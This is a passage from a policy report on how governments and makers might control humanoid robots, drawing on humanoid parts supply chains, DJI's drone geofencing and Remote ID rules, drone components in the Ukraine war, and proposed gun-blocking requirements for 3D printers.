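Chinese suppliers account for much of the fall in prices. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Bank of America put the parts for a humanoid at about $35,000 by the end of 2025, assuming that most came from China, and expected the figure to fall to between $13,000 and $17,000 in the 2030s. These are analysts' models of full-size machines, so they are of little use for working out the exact cost of a small one.

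By Morgan Stanley's two figures, a government that cut robot makers off from Chinese parts would nearly triple their costs, which would badly hurt a company trying to replace factory workers. But if the price of an R1 rose in the same proportion, it would be about $13,000, roughly what a G1 costs now, and many individuals could still afford one.

### Magnets, gears, screws and hands

The strongest upstream chokepoint is magnets. Most robot motors use permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, and the International Energy Agency estimates that China makes about 94% of these magnets.

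In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. The elements include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. China's magnet exports in May were 74% lower than a year earlier, at about 1,240 tonnes. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. Elon Musk told investors that the restrictions had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not have a military use. China then approved more licences, and by August its magnet exports had passed the previous year's level.

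The chokepoint is real but a poor tool for limiting the number of robots. Analysts commonly estimate that a full-size humanoid needs 2 to 4 kg of magnets. Even at 4 kg each, that May's low exports would have been enough for about 300,000 humanoids, roughly eight times the number shipped in the first nine months of 2026. A general magnet shortage would halt car factories long before it made robots scarce.

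China can instead refuse licences to particular companies, and its demand for assurances about military use works like a know-your-customer check. The check applies to the robot maker or motor factory, not the robot's eventual buyer. Most humanoid makers are in China and do not need an export licence for magnets, so strict enforcement would mainly handicap their foreign competitors.

Other parts are weaker candidates:

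- **Gear reducers** turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems dominates one precise type, but Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive make competing products, and many legged robots use simpler planetary gears.
- **Planetary roller screws** turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. VerWey cites financial analysts who regard them as a bottleneck, along with tactile sensors and some force sensors, because nobody can yet mass-produce them. European firms have long been leading suppliers. Many small humanoids use only rotating joints, however, and do not need these screws.
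- **Hands** are difficult to make both durable and dexterous, but no single company controls the supply. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have published a design for a robot hand, the LEAP Hand, that costs about $2,000 to build from widely available parts.

The bottlenecks in screws and sensors are also likely to be temporary. Parts makers have had little reason to build large factories for a market of a few thousand robots a year. As orders grow, firms can earn more by making the scarce parts more cheaply.

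### Developer and consumer editions

Unitree sells some of its robots in editions that differ in how much of the software an owner can change. The company warns in its shop that the ordinary R1 does not support "secondary development", meaning that Unitree does not let buyers write their own programs for it. To do that, customers must contact the sales team and buy the EDU edition. Xinhua's report appears to contradict this because it described the R1 as open to development and customisation without mentioning editions.

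The EDU edition comes with a software development kit for writing programs that control the robot, according to Robots Asia's *Unitree R1*. It also works with ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, so a university group can use existing navigation or vision programs. On robots with this kind of access, a developer can usually choose between high-level commands, such as walking forward, and direct control of each joint. Direct control lets the developer completely replace the maker's way of moving the robot.

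Robotics laboratories need robots they can reprogram. Research and education are among Unitree's main markets, so the company has a strong reason to keep selling such robots. The reprogrammable EDU edition of the G1 starts at about $43,500, more than three times the price of the basic G1.

The difference between the editions is therefore mainly commercial. A maker that locks its consumer robots can charge researchers more for the same hardware, but the lock does not reflect any judgement about which customers are dangerous. Having separate editions could still help a regulator. Buyers of the EDU edition already have to deal with a salesperson, who could ask who they are and what they plan to do. Such questions would burden a university much less than a family buying a toy.

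Researchers and owners have also bypassed the restrictions that makers place on their robots, so a rule that limited screening to developer editions would miss some of the people who most wanted to avoid being screened.

### Robots built from published designs

People can also build robots themselves. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a design for a walking robot whose parts cost less than $5,000. Builders order the components from online shops and make the gearboxes on desktop 3D printers. Stanford University's ToddlerBot, a smaller humanoid, costs less than $6,000. People who need only a robot arm can build the SO-101, an open design supported by the AI company Hugging Face, for a little over $100.

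These designs are useful in teaching and research, and they remain available whatever happens to their developers. K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up that had taken orders for an open-source humanoid, closed in November 2025 and released its designs to the public. Regulators can no longer ask the company to stop selling robots or to issue an update.

Home-built robots are not yet a good substitute for commercial ones. They are generally small and weak, and they take time and skill to build and debug. Few people will bother while an R1 costs $4,500. But if governments made finished robots hard to buy, more people would build their own, using motors, bearings and circuit boards that have many other uses. Strict controls on robot sellers would have the least effect on technically skilled buyers, who may also be the most able to misuse a robot.

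### Repairs, spare parts and updates

The best argument that makers will keep some control is that robots break. A humanoid has dozens of moving joints, falls over and wears out its battery. At the BMW plant, Figure AI found that its robot's forearm failed more often than any other part. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot described long-term maintenance as a challenge separate from designing or mass-producing a robot. An owner who depends on one company for new joints, batteries and software has to stay on good terms with it, which gives the company a hold over its customers that sellers of simpler goods don't have.

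This dependence is strongest when a robot needs the maker's servers, but even then it can end. Moxie, a companion robot for children, relied on an online AI model run by its maker, Embodied. When the company ran out of money in December 2024, it warned owners that their robots would soon stop working. It then released software that let owners run a replacement server at home.

Renting gives suppliers more lasting control. AgiBot's small humanoids are popular in China's market for hired entertainment robots. A rental company still owns its robots, knows who has each one, expects it back and can refuse the next booking, which makes it what Kraakman calls a chaperone. If most people came to rent humanoids rather than buy them, governments would have far more gatekeepers to work with. But falling prices give people less reason to rent.

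For robots that people own outright, the makers' hold is weaker than it looks:

- A cheap robot may not be worth repairing. An owner can buy a second one, or take parts from a broken one.
- Popular models attract independent repairers and makers of compatible parts, as phones and cars have done. Several US states, including California and Minnesota, already require makers of many electronic products to provide parts and repair instructions. Similar laws for robots would help honest owners but reduce the makers' control.
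- Owners can decline updates. A robot that works without a network connection will keep running its old software, including any changes that its owner has made.
- Some makers will disappear. With more than 150 companies in China alone, many robots will probably outlive the firms that made them.

Maintenance therefore gives makers the most influence over businesses that run many robots every day, because breakdowns cost those businesses money and they want service contracts. It gives makers little influence over someone who needs a robot to work for only one afternoon.

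## Consumer drones: no-fly limits, registration and Remote ID

Small camera drones are the closest thing to a mass-market robot that governments have tried to control. They are cheap, millions of people own them, and one can do serious harm if it hits an aircraft. At first, much of the control came from limits that the biggest maker built into its drones. The emphasis has since moved to identifying the person flying.

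### How DJI took over the market

A market with many sellers can come to be dominated by one. Dozens of firms sold consumer drones in the mid-2010s, but most of the business went to DJI, a company founded in Shenzhen in 2006. Its first Phantom, released in 2013, was ready to fly out of the box. DJI made many of its own key components, and it cut prices and replaced models faster than its rivals could. The American firm 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016, and GoPro did the same in 2018.

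ASSURE, a group of universities funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has used radio sensors to identify which drones people fly. DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI made more than 96% of the drones ASSURE detected in data collected through November 2025. Skydio, an American company, made slightly more than 1%.

The sensors pick up only drones that broadcast their identity, so they miss many racing and home-built models. They may also undercount Skydio drones, because a handheld receiver that DroneXL (2025) tested did not detect them. ASSURE's *sUAS Traffic Analysis* estimated DJI's share of sales at about 76%, still enough for one company's software to affect most consumer drones. Humanoid makers could consolidate in the same way, so the large number of Chinese robot firms today is weak evidence that robots will never have a chokepoint.

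The US government had little legal power over DJI's software, however. It could restrict DJI's sales, as it did in December 2025 when it stopped authorising new foreign-made drones, but it never required the limits that DJI voluntarily placed on where its drones could fly.

### How geofencing worked

DJI introduced its geofencing system, GEO, in 2013 to stop customers from accidentally flying near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. The drone worked out its position by GPS, and its software compared that position with a stored map. What happened next depended on the type of zone:

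- **Warning zones:** the app showed a message, and the user could fly.
- **Authorisation zones:** the drone would not take off until a user with a verified account unlocked the area.
- **Restricted zones:** the drone would not take off without an unlocking licence from DJI. The user had to apply for one and wait for a manual review.

This was unusually selective for a built-in control, because a fire service could get permission to fly beside an airport while a tourist with the same drone could not. DJI also kept the power to grant or refuse permission long after the sale, which made the company what Kraakman calls a chaperone.

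The system covered only DJI's drones, and hobbyists and small businesses found ways to remove the limits. DJI tried to block these workarounds with firmware updates. Even for ordinary users, the limits may have stopped few flights. Inside Unmanned Systems' *13 Days in May* reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tracked DJI drones for 13 days and found that geofencing stopped only two flights, about 1% of the total. That figure leaves out anyone who checked the map and decided to fly elsewhere, which was the effect DJI most wanted.

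### Why DJI replaced the limits with warnings

On 13 January 2025, DJI began turning its US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app still alerts users who fly near restricted airspace, but they can dismiss the alert and carry on. DJI had started the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier. In November 2025, it announced that it would extend the change to all its remaining markets (DJI, 2025).

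DJI said it had always meant the old system to educate users, not to enforce the law. Regulators had had more than a decade to make geofencing compulsory but had chosen to hold operators responsible instead. The limits also got in the way of legitimate work. The FAA's automated system, LAANC, could approve a flight near an airport instantly, but the operator then had to wait for DJI to approve it too. Police and fire services faced the same delay in emergencies. DJI's map also followed an international standard for the airspace around airports, which did not always match the FAA's data.

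Critics thought DJI was trusting its customers too much. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) cited a DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles and asked whether some pilots were capable of following the rules. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) warned that removing geofencing could lead to more flights into controlled airspace and over protected sites.

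The collision is a poor argument for the old system, because it happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the limits. DJI's defence is also weak, because the company said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but gave no figures.

Field studies don't settle the matter either. *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Wallace, Robbins and colleagues, 2020), conducted while the hard limits were still in force, found that 34% of detected flights went above the maximum altitude for their location. In ASSURE's 2025 data, the equivalent figure was 58%. The whole increase cannot be attributed to DJI, because the two studies covered different places and some of the high flights may have had special permission. But the earlier figure shows that many people broke altitude limits even when geofencing was strictest.

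The change also shows how fragile a voluntary control is. Geofencing annoyed paying customers, and DJI had no legal duty to keep it. The company could remove the feature from drones already in use through a software update, the same method it had used to improve it.

### Registration and pilot tests

US law puts most of the responsibility on operators. Owners must register their drones with the FAA, unless a drone weighs 0.55 pounds (250 g) or less and they fly it only for recreation. One registration covers all the drones a recreational flyer owns. Recreational flyers take a free online safety test called TRUST, while commercial pilots must pass a knowledge test to get a certificate.

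FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives these totals for November 2025:

| Record | Number |
|---|---|
| Commercial drone registrations | 453,635 |
| Recreational flyer registrations | 371,334 |
| Paper registrations, typically for drones above 55 pounds | 12,544 |
| Certified commercial pilots | 481,760 |
| TRUST certificates issued | 1,226,168 |

The FAA has issued more than three TRUST certificates for every current recreational registration. Some of the difference must be people who failed to register, but registrations also expire after three years, and someone with a very light drone needs only the certificate.

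Recreational registration was once far higher. In January 2018, hobbyists accounted for 878,000 of the first million registrations, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S.-Registered Drones Now Number 1 Million* (2018). Since then, DJI has designed its Mini drones to weigh just under 250 g so that their owners can avoid registering. The DJI Mini 4 Pro was the most common model in ASSURE's 2025 data, at 19% of drones detected. Makers of small robots would have the same incentive to design products that qualify for any exemption.

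EU and UK rules cover many of the light camera drones that US registration leaves out. In the EU, the operator of a drone under 250 g must register if the drone has a camera and is not a toy. In the UK, people have needed to pass an online test to fly any drone of 100 g or more since January 2026. EU rules also require many new drones to warn pilots about restricted zones, so a version of DJI's alerts is compulsory there.

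### What Remote ID broadcasts

A registration number on a drone is useless to someone watching it from the ground. Remote ID solves this with a radio broadcast that works like a digital number plate. ASSURE lists what a drone must send, at least once a second:

- a serial number or temporary session number
- the drone's position, altitude and speed
- the position of the operator's controls or, for some drones, the take-off point
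- the time
- any emergency status, if the equipment is built in.

The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone can see the drone's number and its operator's location. Only the FAA can match the number to the owner's name, which it can give to authorised police and security agencies. The FAA originally proposed requiring drones to send the data over the internet as well, which would have let authorities follow them from a distance. It dropped that requirement because of technical problems and public opposition.

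Range is a serious limitation. The company that supplied ASSURE's sensors estimated their range at about 3 nautical miles in cities and 7 in the countryside. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* also found discrepancies between makers' specifications and the broadcasts' actual performance.

Most new drones have Remote ID built in. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) describes a requirement that operators be unable to switch it off and that the drone check it before take-off. This built-in control has the same weakness as geofencing if an owner can change the software. US rules do not require the messages to be authenticated, as *TBRD* (2025) notes, so a receiver cannot be sure that a broadcast is genuine.

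Owners of older or home-built drones can attach a separate broadcast module. Drones without Remote ID may fly only at approved sites, such as model aircraft clubs, unless they are exempt from registration. Even this simple addition was difficult to make to drones already in use. The rule took effect in September 2023, but the FAA delayed enforcement for six months because modules were hard to get and it had not yet processed many applications for approved sites.

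### How many drones comply

Nobody knows what share of drones in the air broadcast Remote ID. ASSURE's 2025 study recorded about 6,000 flights, mostly in Indiana, but its sensors could not detect drones that were not broadcasting. Measuring the share would require comparing Remote ID signals with detections from another source, such as radar or cameras.

The FAA's registration database is the best available substitute for a count of drones broadcasting Remote ID. In April 2025, 50% of its 415,095 commercial registrations and 31% of its 456,169 recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, or about 40% overall. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) treated these figures as the shares of drones that were broadcasting, but they only show what owners had entered in their records. Some owners will have equipment they never listed, and others may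 have stopped flying.

Some larger drones appear to do no better. The lawyer behind Rupprecht Law checked the paper registrations for drones from four makers, including agricultural spraying drones, and found that about 62% appeared not to comply. Almost none listed a broadcast module. The check was informal and covered only brands the lawyer dealt with regularly, so it is weak evidence about large drones in general.

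Makers have also been slow to comply. In early 2024 the drone-tracking company SkySafe graded seven brands. According to ASDNews (2024), only Skydio got the top grade and three brands were not compliant at all. One of those, EXO, sold rebranded drones from another manufacturer, including a model with no Remote ID markings. Rebranding is common in commodity hardware and makes it harder for a regulator to work out which company should fix a fault.

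### Police access and fines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was developing a way for police to look up a drone's owner directly, but had no plan or timeline for releasing it. The 23 police and drone groups GAO interviewed were not chosen as a representative sample, so the findings do not show how common the problem was. When people reported mysterious drones across the north-eastern US in late 2024, local police still could not search drone owners' records themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

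The FAA rarely fines drone operators. Autonomy Global's *Hammer and Nails* reports that the FAA's published figures list 18 fines for violations between 2023 and 2025. They ranged from $1,771 to $36,770, against a maximum of $75,000 per violation, and the largest was for flying near emergency aircraft during a wildfire. In 2025 the FAA also took action against eight pilots' certificates.

Enforcement has since become stricter. In January 2026 the FAA told its staff to take legal action whenever a drone operator endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or flies in connection with another crime. In April it launched a faster process that, according to its announcement, lets first-time offenders get a smaller penalty if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal. These changes make punishment more likely once the FAA has identified an offender, but they don't help it identify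 offenders.

Drone operators obtained 688,716 airspace authorisations through LAANC in the first 11 months of 2025, 9% more than in the same period of 2024. Many people will evidently ask for permission if it is free and quick to get.

### Who can still avoid identification

Remote ID works best against careless people. Someone who flies a new DJI drone over a football match has probably left the broadcast on, so the police can use it to walk over and find them. In ASSURE's 2025 data, about 58% of flights stayed within 0.1 nautical miles of the operator and 93% within half a nautical mile. The chance of being found may also deter others from flying there.

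A determined attacker can use a drone that does not broadcast Remote ID. Anyone can build one from general-purpose parts, and the rule requiring a broadcast module only constrains builders who intend to obey it. Even a working broadcast does not stop a drone. At best, police can use it to find out where to go, but they have little time to respond because flights typically last less than 35 minutes.

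Airports have the most experience of this problem. The FAA has for years received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, although some of the objects pilots report are not drones. In December 2018, reported drones repeatedly closed London's Gatwick Airport and disrupted about 1,000 flights, and the police never found anyone responsible. The trade site DroneLife, which McNabb edits, reported in 2026 that unidentified drones had diverted 19 incoming flights from Luxembourg Airport.

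Some governments have responded with tighter rules about places. According to *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA was consulting in June 2026 on a process for limiting drone flights near certain fixed sites. Beijing has gone much further, banning private possession and storage of drones across the city from 15 November. A ban lets police seize a drone before anyone flies it. But innocent owners also lose the use of their drones, and DroneLife reported that many were selling theirs before the deadline.

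### Would any of this work for ground robots?

Geofencing would be hard to transfer to walking robots. The FAA controls US airspace and publishes a map of where drones need permission, but there is no equivalent map for them. Whether a robot may enter a building depends on the owner and whom they have invited. GPS is also unreliable indoors, so the robot would need another way to locate itself. A maker could still program robots to stay away from a few sensitive outdoor sites, such as airports and prisons. DJI's experience suggests that these limits would need a fast way to approve legitimate users and a law requiring them to stay in place.

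Registration is a better fit for robots in public. A city could require a registration number and a short operator test for anyone using a humanoid on the pavement, much as the FAA does for drones. Deciding which robots to include would be harder. A drone's weight is a reasonable guide to the damage it can do in a crash, but a ground robot's abilities also depend on its arms, hands and software. The basic version of the Unitree R1, for example, has no fingers, though it weighs a hundred times the FAA's registration threshold for drones.

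A robot's broadcast would have to carry different information from a drone's. The operator's position is useful for drones because the operator is usually nearby. But a person can steer a robot over the internet from another country, and an autonomous robot may have no operator, so the registered owner's identity would often be more useful. A constant signal from inside a house would also raise a privacy problem that a drone outdoors does not, because passers-by could learn which homes contain an expensive robot.

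A police officer can walk up to a humanoid in the street, whereas a drone may be hundreds of feet overhead and gone within minutes. A serial number stamped on the robot's frame could therefore do some of what Remote ID does for drones, without a radio. Police could use it to trace the current owner only if people recorded each resale, and someone planning a crime could remove it, as car thieves do with number plates.

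## Drone parts in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of drone rules than peacetime because both armies badly want drones, whereas most peacetime buyers have little reason to evade the rules. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the largest drone maker, Western governments and China have each restricted what one or both sides could buy. *Drones: Decoupling Supply Chains from China* (Tollast, 2025), published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that drone use rose from tens of thousands a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands a month in 2024.

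### DJI stops selling to both sides

DJI announced on 26 April 2022 that it was suspending all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations (DJI, 2022). A month earlier, Ukraine had asked the company to ground any DJI drones that Russia's military was using (Caixin Global, *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine*, 2022). DJI said it was making a statement about its principles, not about either country (Gordon, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*, 2022).

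DJI's suspension of sales in Ukraine had little effect on prices. Volunteers raising money for Ukrainian troops paid about $2,600 for a DJI Mavic 3 before the suspension and $2,900 by mid-2022, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank. Growing wartime demand may explain part of this 12% rise. Resellers in other countries still had DJI's drones. In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister said the country was buying 60% of DJI's production. The Snake Island Institute gives the same share for Mavic drones alone. If the narrower figure is right, Ukraine was the largest market for Mavics 18 months after DJI stopped selling there.

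The suspension also did not affect drones the armies already had. DJI's drones broadcast the operator's location, which Russia could pick up with a DJI receiver called AeroScope. DJI said users could not turn the signal off, but Tollast reports that both armies eventually got round it by modifying the drones' firmware. They also overrode factory settings such as altitude limits.

### Western sanctions on Russia's suppliers

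Western governments tried to cut Russia off from drones and parts by sanctioning the companies involved. In April 2023, for example, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a reseller in the United Arab Emirates that had supplied DJI products to Russian importers. But Tollast found that Russia's supply remained mostly unconstrained and that some Russian units had enough DJI drones to sacrifice the cheaper ones to test Ukraine's jamming.

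Sanctions on Russian drone makers did not stop Chinese firms from supplying them. The Snake Island Institute cites reports that Chinese firms sold at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian companies in 2023 and 2024. *A modem from a Russian drone led reporters to its Chinese maker* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a more recent case. Journalists posing as a Russian military supplier asked the modem's maker for 500 units. The company did not object to the military use and sent them an invoice for $2.87 million, listing three bank accounts. The invoice does not prove that the company would have delivered the modems, but the company failed a basic know-your-customer check.

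Kullab (2026) reports in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* that Russia now depends on China for parts even more than Ukraine does, partly because sanctions have closed other markets to it.

Western export rules also hindered Ukraine, which Western governments were trying to help. In 2022 US licence reviews for military equipment typically took 40 to 45 days, while Chinese drones were available immediately. Several Western defence companies blocked Ukrainian visitors from their websites, citing international regulations.

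### China's export licences

China announced two sets of its own export controls on 31 July 2023, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) summarised. One covered drone parts, from engines to radio equipment, and had no end date. The other covered drones themselves and would last up to two years. It applied to drones that could fly out of the operator's sight and stay up for at least 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kg at take-off or 4 kg empty, and had certain features such as powerful radios, according to the defence news site TurDef. Exporters had to apply for a licence and show who would use the product and for what (TechNode 2023), so the controls worked as a know-your-customer rule checked by officials.

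China tightened the rules on 1 September 2024, replacing the temporary control with a ban on exporting any civilian drone for military or terrorist use, including models not on its control list, according to Fortune (2024). It also required licences for infrared cameras, targeting lasers, motion sensors and radio equipment above certain standards, as Caixin Global (2024) reported. In practice, the rules made it harder for Ukrainian firms to get even ordinary motors and cameras, especially by parcel post.

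The Snake Island Institute and a Ukrainian industry council asked 30 manufacturers about these problems in 2025. Twelve reported delayed deliveries from China, and seven mentioned customs or logistics restrictions. The sample is small for an industry of several hundred firms, but it suggests that the controls inconvenienced many manufacturers without halting production.

Reports differ on how much prices rose. By February 2024 some components had tripled in price, and by mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items, citing the cost and risk of export licences. Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, said that buying through third countries added only 1–2% to the price and that delays were the bigger problem. Intermediaries in Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates have supplied Ukraine. The largest price rises probably reflect shortages of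 particular parts, and Russian and Ukrainian firms also pushed prices up by bidding against each other.

### Drone production since 2022

Ukraine's production grew throughout this period. The table combines estimates from RUSI and Tollast with public statements by the two countries' presidents. Volodymyr Zelensky gave the 2026 figure in July, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). Vladimir Putin gave the Russian figures in 2024 and 2025.

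| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | – |
| 2023 | About 600,000 first-person-view drones | About 140,000 |
| 2024 | More than 2.2 million | More than 1.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.5 million (projected) | – |
| 2026 | 10 million a year | – |

A first-person-view drone is a small, agile drone that its pilot flies using live video from its camera. The figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different types of drone. Both presidents also had reasons to give high numbers, and Zelensky may have been describing what factories could make. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues had already said that manufacturers could make up to 10 million a year if they received enough orders. In March 2026, DroneXL (2026) put Ukraine's use at 9,000 drones a day, which is only about 3.3 million a year.

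There is little doubt that drone deliveries to Ukraine's state procurement agency have risen. The agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*.

Recent Russian totals are harder to find. In September 2025 Ukraine's defence minister said the country needed 400,000 unmanned systems a month to compete with Russia, which suggests Russia was also making or buying millions a year.

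Ukraine's imports of drone components also grew, from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024, the first full year of China's controls. The controls delayed parts and often raised their prices, but both armies still got more drones every year.

The armies could also absorb large rises in the price of drones. Some first-person-view drones cost less than $500, so an army would still buy them if the price doubled. Tollast compares them with one long-range anti-tank missile that costs $250,000.

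### How many of the parts are Chinese

Nearly every drone on both sides contains materials or components from China, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from a Washington think tank. Ukraine's customs records suggest a rapid move away from Chinese suppliers:

| Period | China's share of Ukraine's drone-part imports |
|---|---|
| January–May 2024 | 89% |
| First half of 2025 | About 38% |
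| January–August 2026 | 28% |

These figures exaggerate the change. They count only parts that came directly from China, and Kullab reports that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. They also measure China's share of imports, not its share of the parts in a finished drone. In the 2025 survey, 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported components from China.

Ukraine has replaced some Chinese parts with its own. Three years ago, Vyriy used Chinese suppliers for nearly 90% of the components in its attack drones. Babenko says that 70–80% are now made in Ukraine. The Chinese share varies by company and can still reach 40%, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026). Parts assembled in Ukraine may also contain Chinese components. For instance, Ukrainian firms make battery packs from imported cells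 and motors from imported magnets.

### Open-source software and interchangeable parts

Ukrainian manufacturers could change suppliers partly because small drones are modular. A drone's flight controller is a small computer that uses the pilot's commands and sensor readings to set the speed of each motor. DJI supplies both the controller and the software for its own drones, so a customer who loses access to DJI has to replace the whole system. Many first-person-view drones run open-source flight software, such as Betaflight or ArduPilot, which anyone can download, alter and use on controllers from many makers. If one controller maker stops selling, a drone manufacturer can buy from another and keep much of its software and its pilots' experience. Nobody can withdraw the software, because thousands of people already have copies.

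The Chinese firm SpeedyBee once dominated the supply of flight controllers in Ukraine. Vyriy now sells an alternative with a European processor and a Japanese motion sensor. The processor is also replaceable. Tollast notes that a Chinese company makes a chip comparable to the European ones that many flight controllers use.

Not every part is easy to replace, though. Vyriy's controller still uses a Chinese chip to display flight data on the pilot's video, and the Snake Island Institute found no other affordable chip for the job. Avoiding Chinese parts is also expensive. In 2025 a flight controller and matching motor controller that met US rules against Chinese components cost at least $180, compared with about $70 for a SpeedyBee set. According to DroneXL, a Chinese motor costs around $70 and a Ukrainian equivalent about $150.

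Humanoid robots are so far less modular than drones. Open-source software such as ROS 2 runs on many of them, but a joint from one maker's robot will not usually fit another's. A manufacturer that lost its joint supplier might have to redesign its robot. If robot parts become as standardised as drone parts, manufacturers will be able to switch suppliers more easily.

### What China could still cut off

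China has never tried to stop all supplies to either side, so the war does not show that a complete embargo would fail. China's enforcement has been inconsistent, and its factories earn money from both armies. Its Foreign Ministry describes its approach to military exports as "prudent and responsible" and says it opposes military use of civilian drones.

A real embargo would do far more damage than the licences have. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, a Ukrainian firm that makes drone cameras, told Kullab that losing Chinese supplies would leave Ukraine "blinded". Taganskyi said Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. Oleksandr Yakovenko of the drone maker TAF Industries estimated that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60% and cut production by a similar proportion. If Ukraine now makes 10 million drones a year,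 it would still make millions after such a cut. But this estimate comes from a single executive and assumes Western suppliers could deliver the parts.

China can also favour one side. In the first half of 2023, before its controls took effect, its direct drone shipments to Russia were worth $14.5 million, 72 times as much as those to Ukraine, according to a New York Times investigation that Tollast cites. The comparison leaves out Ukraine's large purchases through other countries, but it shows why Ukraine worries about whom Chinese suppliers will serve first.

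This dependence has also affected European policy. In August 2026 Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from EU procurement rules to buy Chinese drone components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026). The rules were meant to keep Chinese parts out of European-funded weapons, but alternatives were scarce.

### Could a small group do the same?

Russia and Ukraine could get around these controls partly because they are states. Ukraine's parliament waived import taxes on drones and components in 2023, and its government funded hundreds of new manufacturers. Yakovenko was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory making about 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the factory. No lone buyer or small group has that kind of money, and most would have to hide their purchases from the police in their own country.

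The war's best evidence on small buyers comes from the volunteers who bought Mavics for Ukrainian troops. They kept finding drones after DJI's suspension and paid only slightly more. But neighbouring governments supported Ukraine and had little reason to stop them, so their success is weak evidence that a group could buy drones when its own government is trying to prevent it.

Delays and price rises would matter much less to a small group that needs only a few drones than to an army that loses thousands a week. China's 2023 controls on complete drones also left out most small camera drones, because they weigh far less than 7 kg.

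## 3D printers that must refuse to print guns

3D printers build objects in layers from a digital design. In New York and California, new printers will have to block jobs that would produce a gun or certain gun parts, but only if experts find that the technology is feasible. Neither state's requirement is in force yet. Unlike export controls on drone parts, which limit who can get the hardware, these requirements will still let people buy a printer without a background check. The control is built into the machine, like DJI's no-fly zones, though DJI adopted those voluntarily.

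3D printers are commodity hardware. The number worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, according to an industry association's chairman quoted in Lieb (2026). Reliable models start at about $250.

### From guns to files to printers

US gun law mostly works through licensed manufacturers and dealers. Manufacturers put a serial number on each gun, and dealers run a background check on each buyer. People who make guns at home usually skip both steps. Police call these guns "ghost guns" because they cannot trace them.

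Lawmakers first extended the rules to unfinished guns. Online shops had been selling kits of parts that buyers could easily turn into a working gun. In April 2022 the federal firearms agency adopted a rule that treats such kits as firearms, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. California passed similar laws and now bars anyone without a state manufacturer's licence from 3D-printing a gun, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2047* (2026). As kits became harder to get, more people began printing parts instead, according to *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws.

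Lawmakers also tried to control the digital files. The first design for a fully printed gun appeared online in 2013. Everytown cites a 2023 study that found more than 1,000 different designs in 2,100 places online. New York's budget act, *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (New York State Legislature, 2026), makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly give gun-making files to anyone who lacks both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence. It exempts senders who reasonably believe the recipient will not misuse the files. California allows lawsuits against people who distribute such files. These laws may discourage people from sharing new designs, but they cannot remove copies people have already downloaded.

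Police can't easily see what someone prints at home. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) noted that printing a gun without a licence was already illegal, but that there were "no true barriers" to doing it. Governments can, however, identify the companies that make the printers. In July 2026 a group of US prosecutors asked three large makers, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to adopt blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

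All three companies are Chinese, so New York has little power over their factories, but it can ban sales of their printers in the state. In *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, Farrar expects makers to add the feature everywhere because New York and California are such large markets.

### How many printed guns police find

The most widely quoted figures cover all home-made guns. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a US Justice Department report that Lieb cites. The report did not include a separate count of 3D-printed guns.

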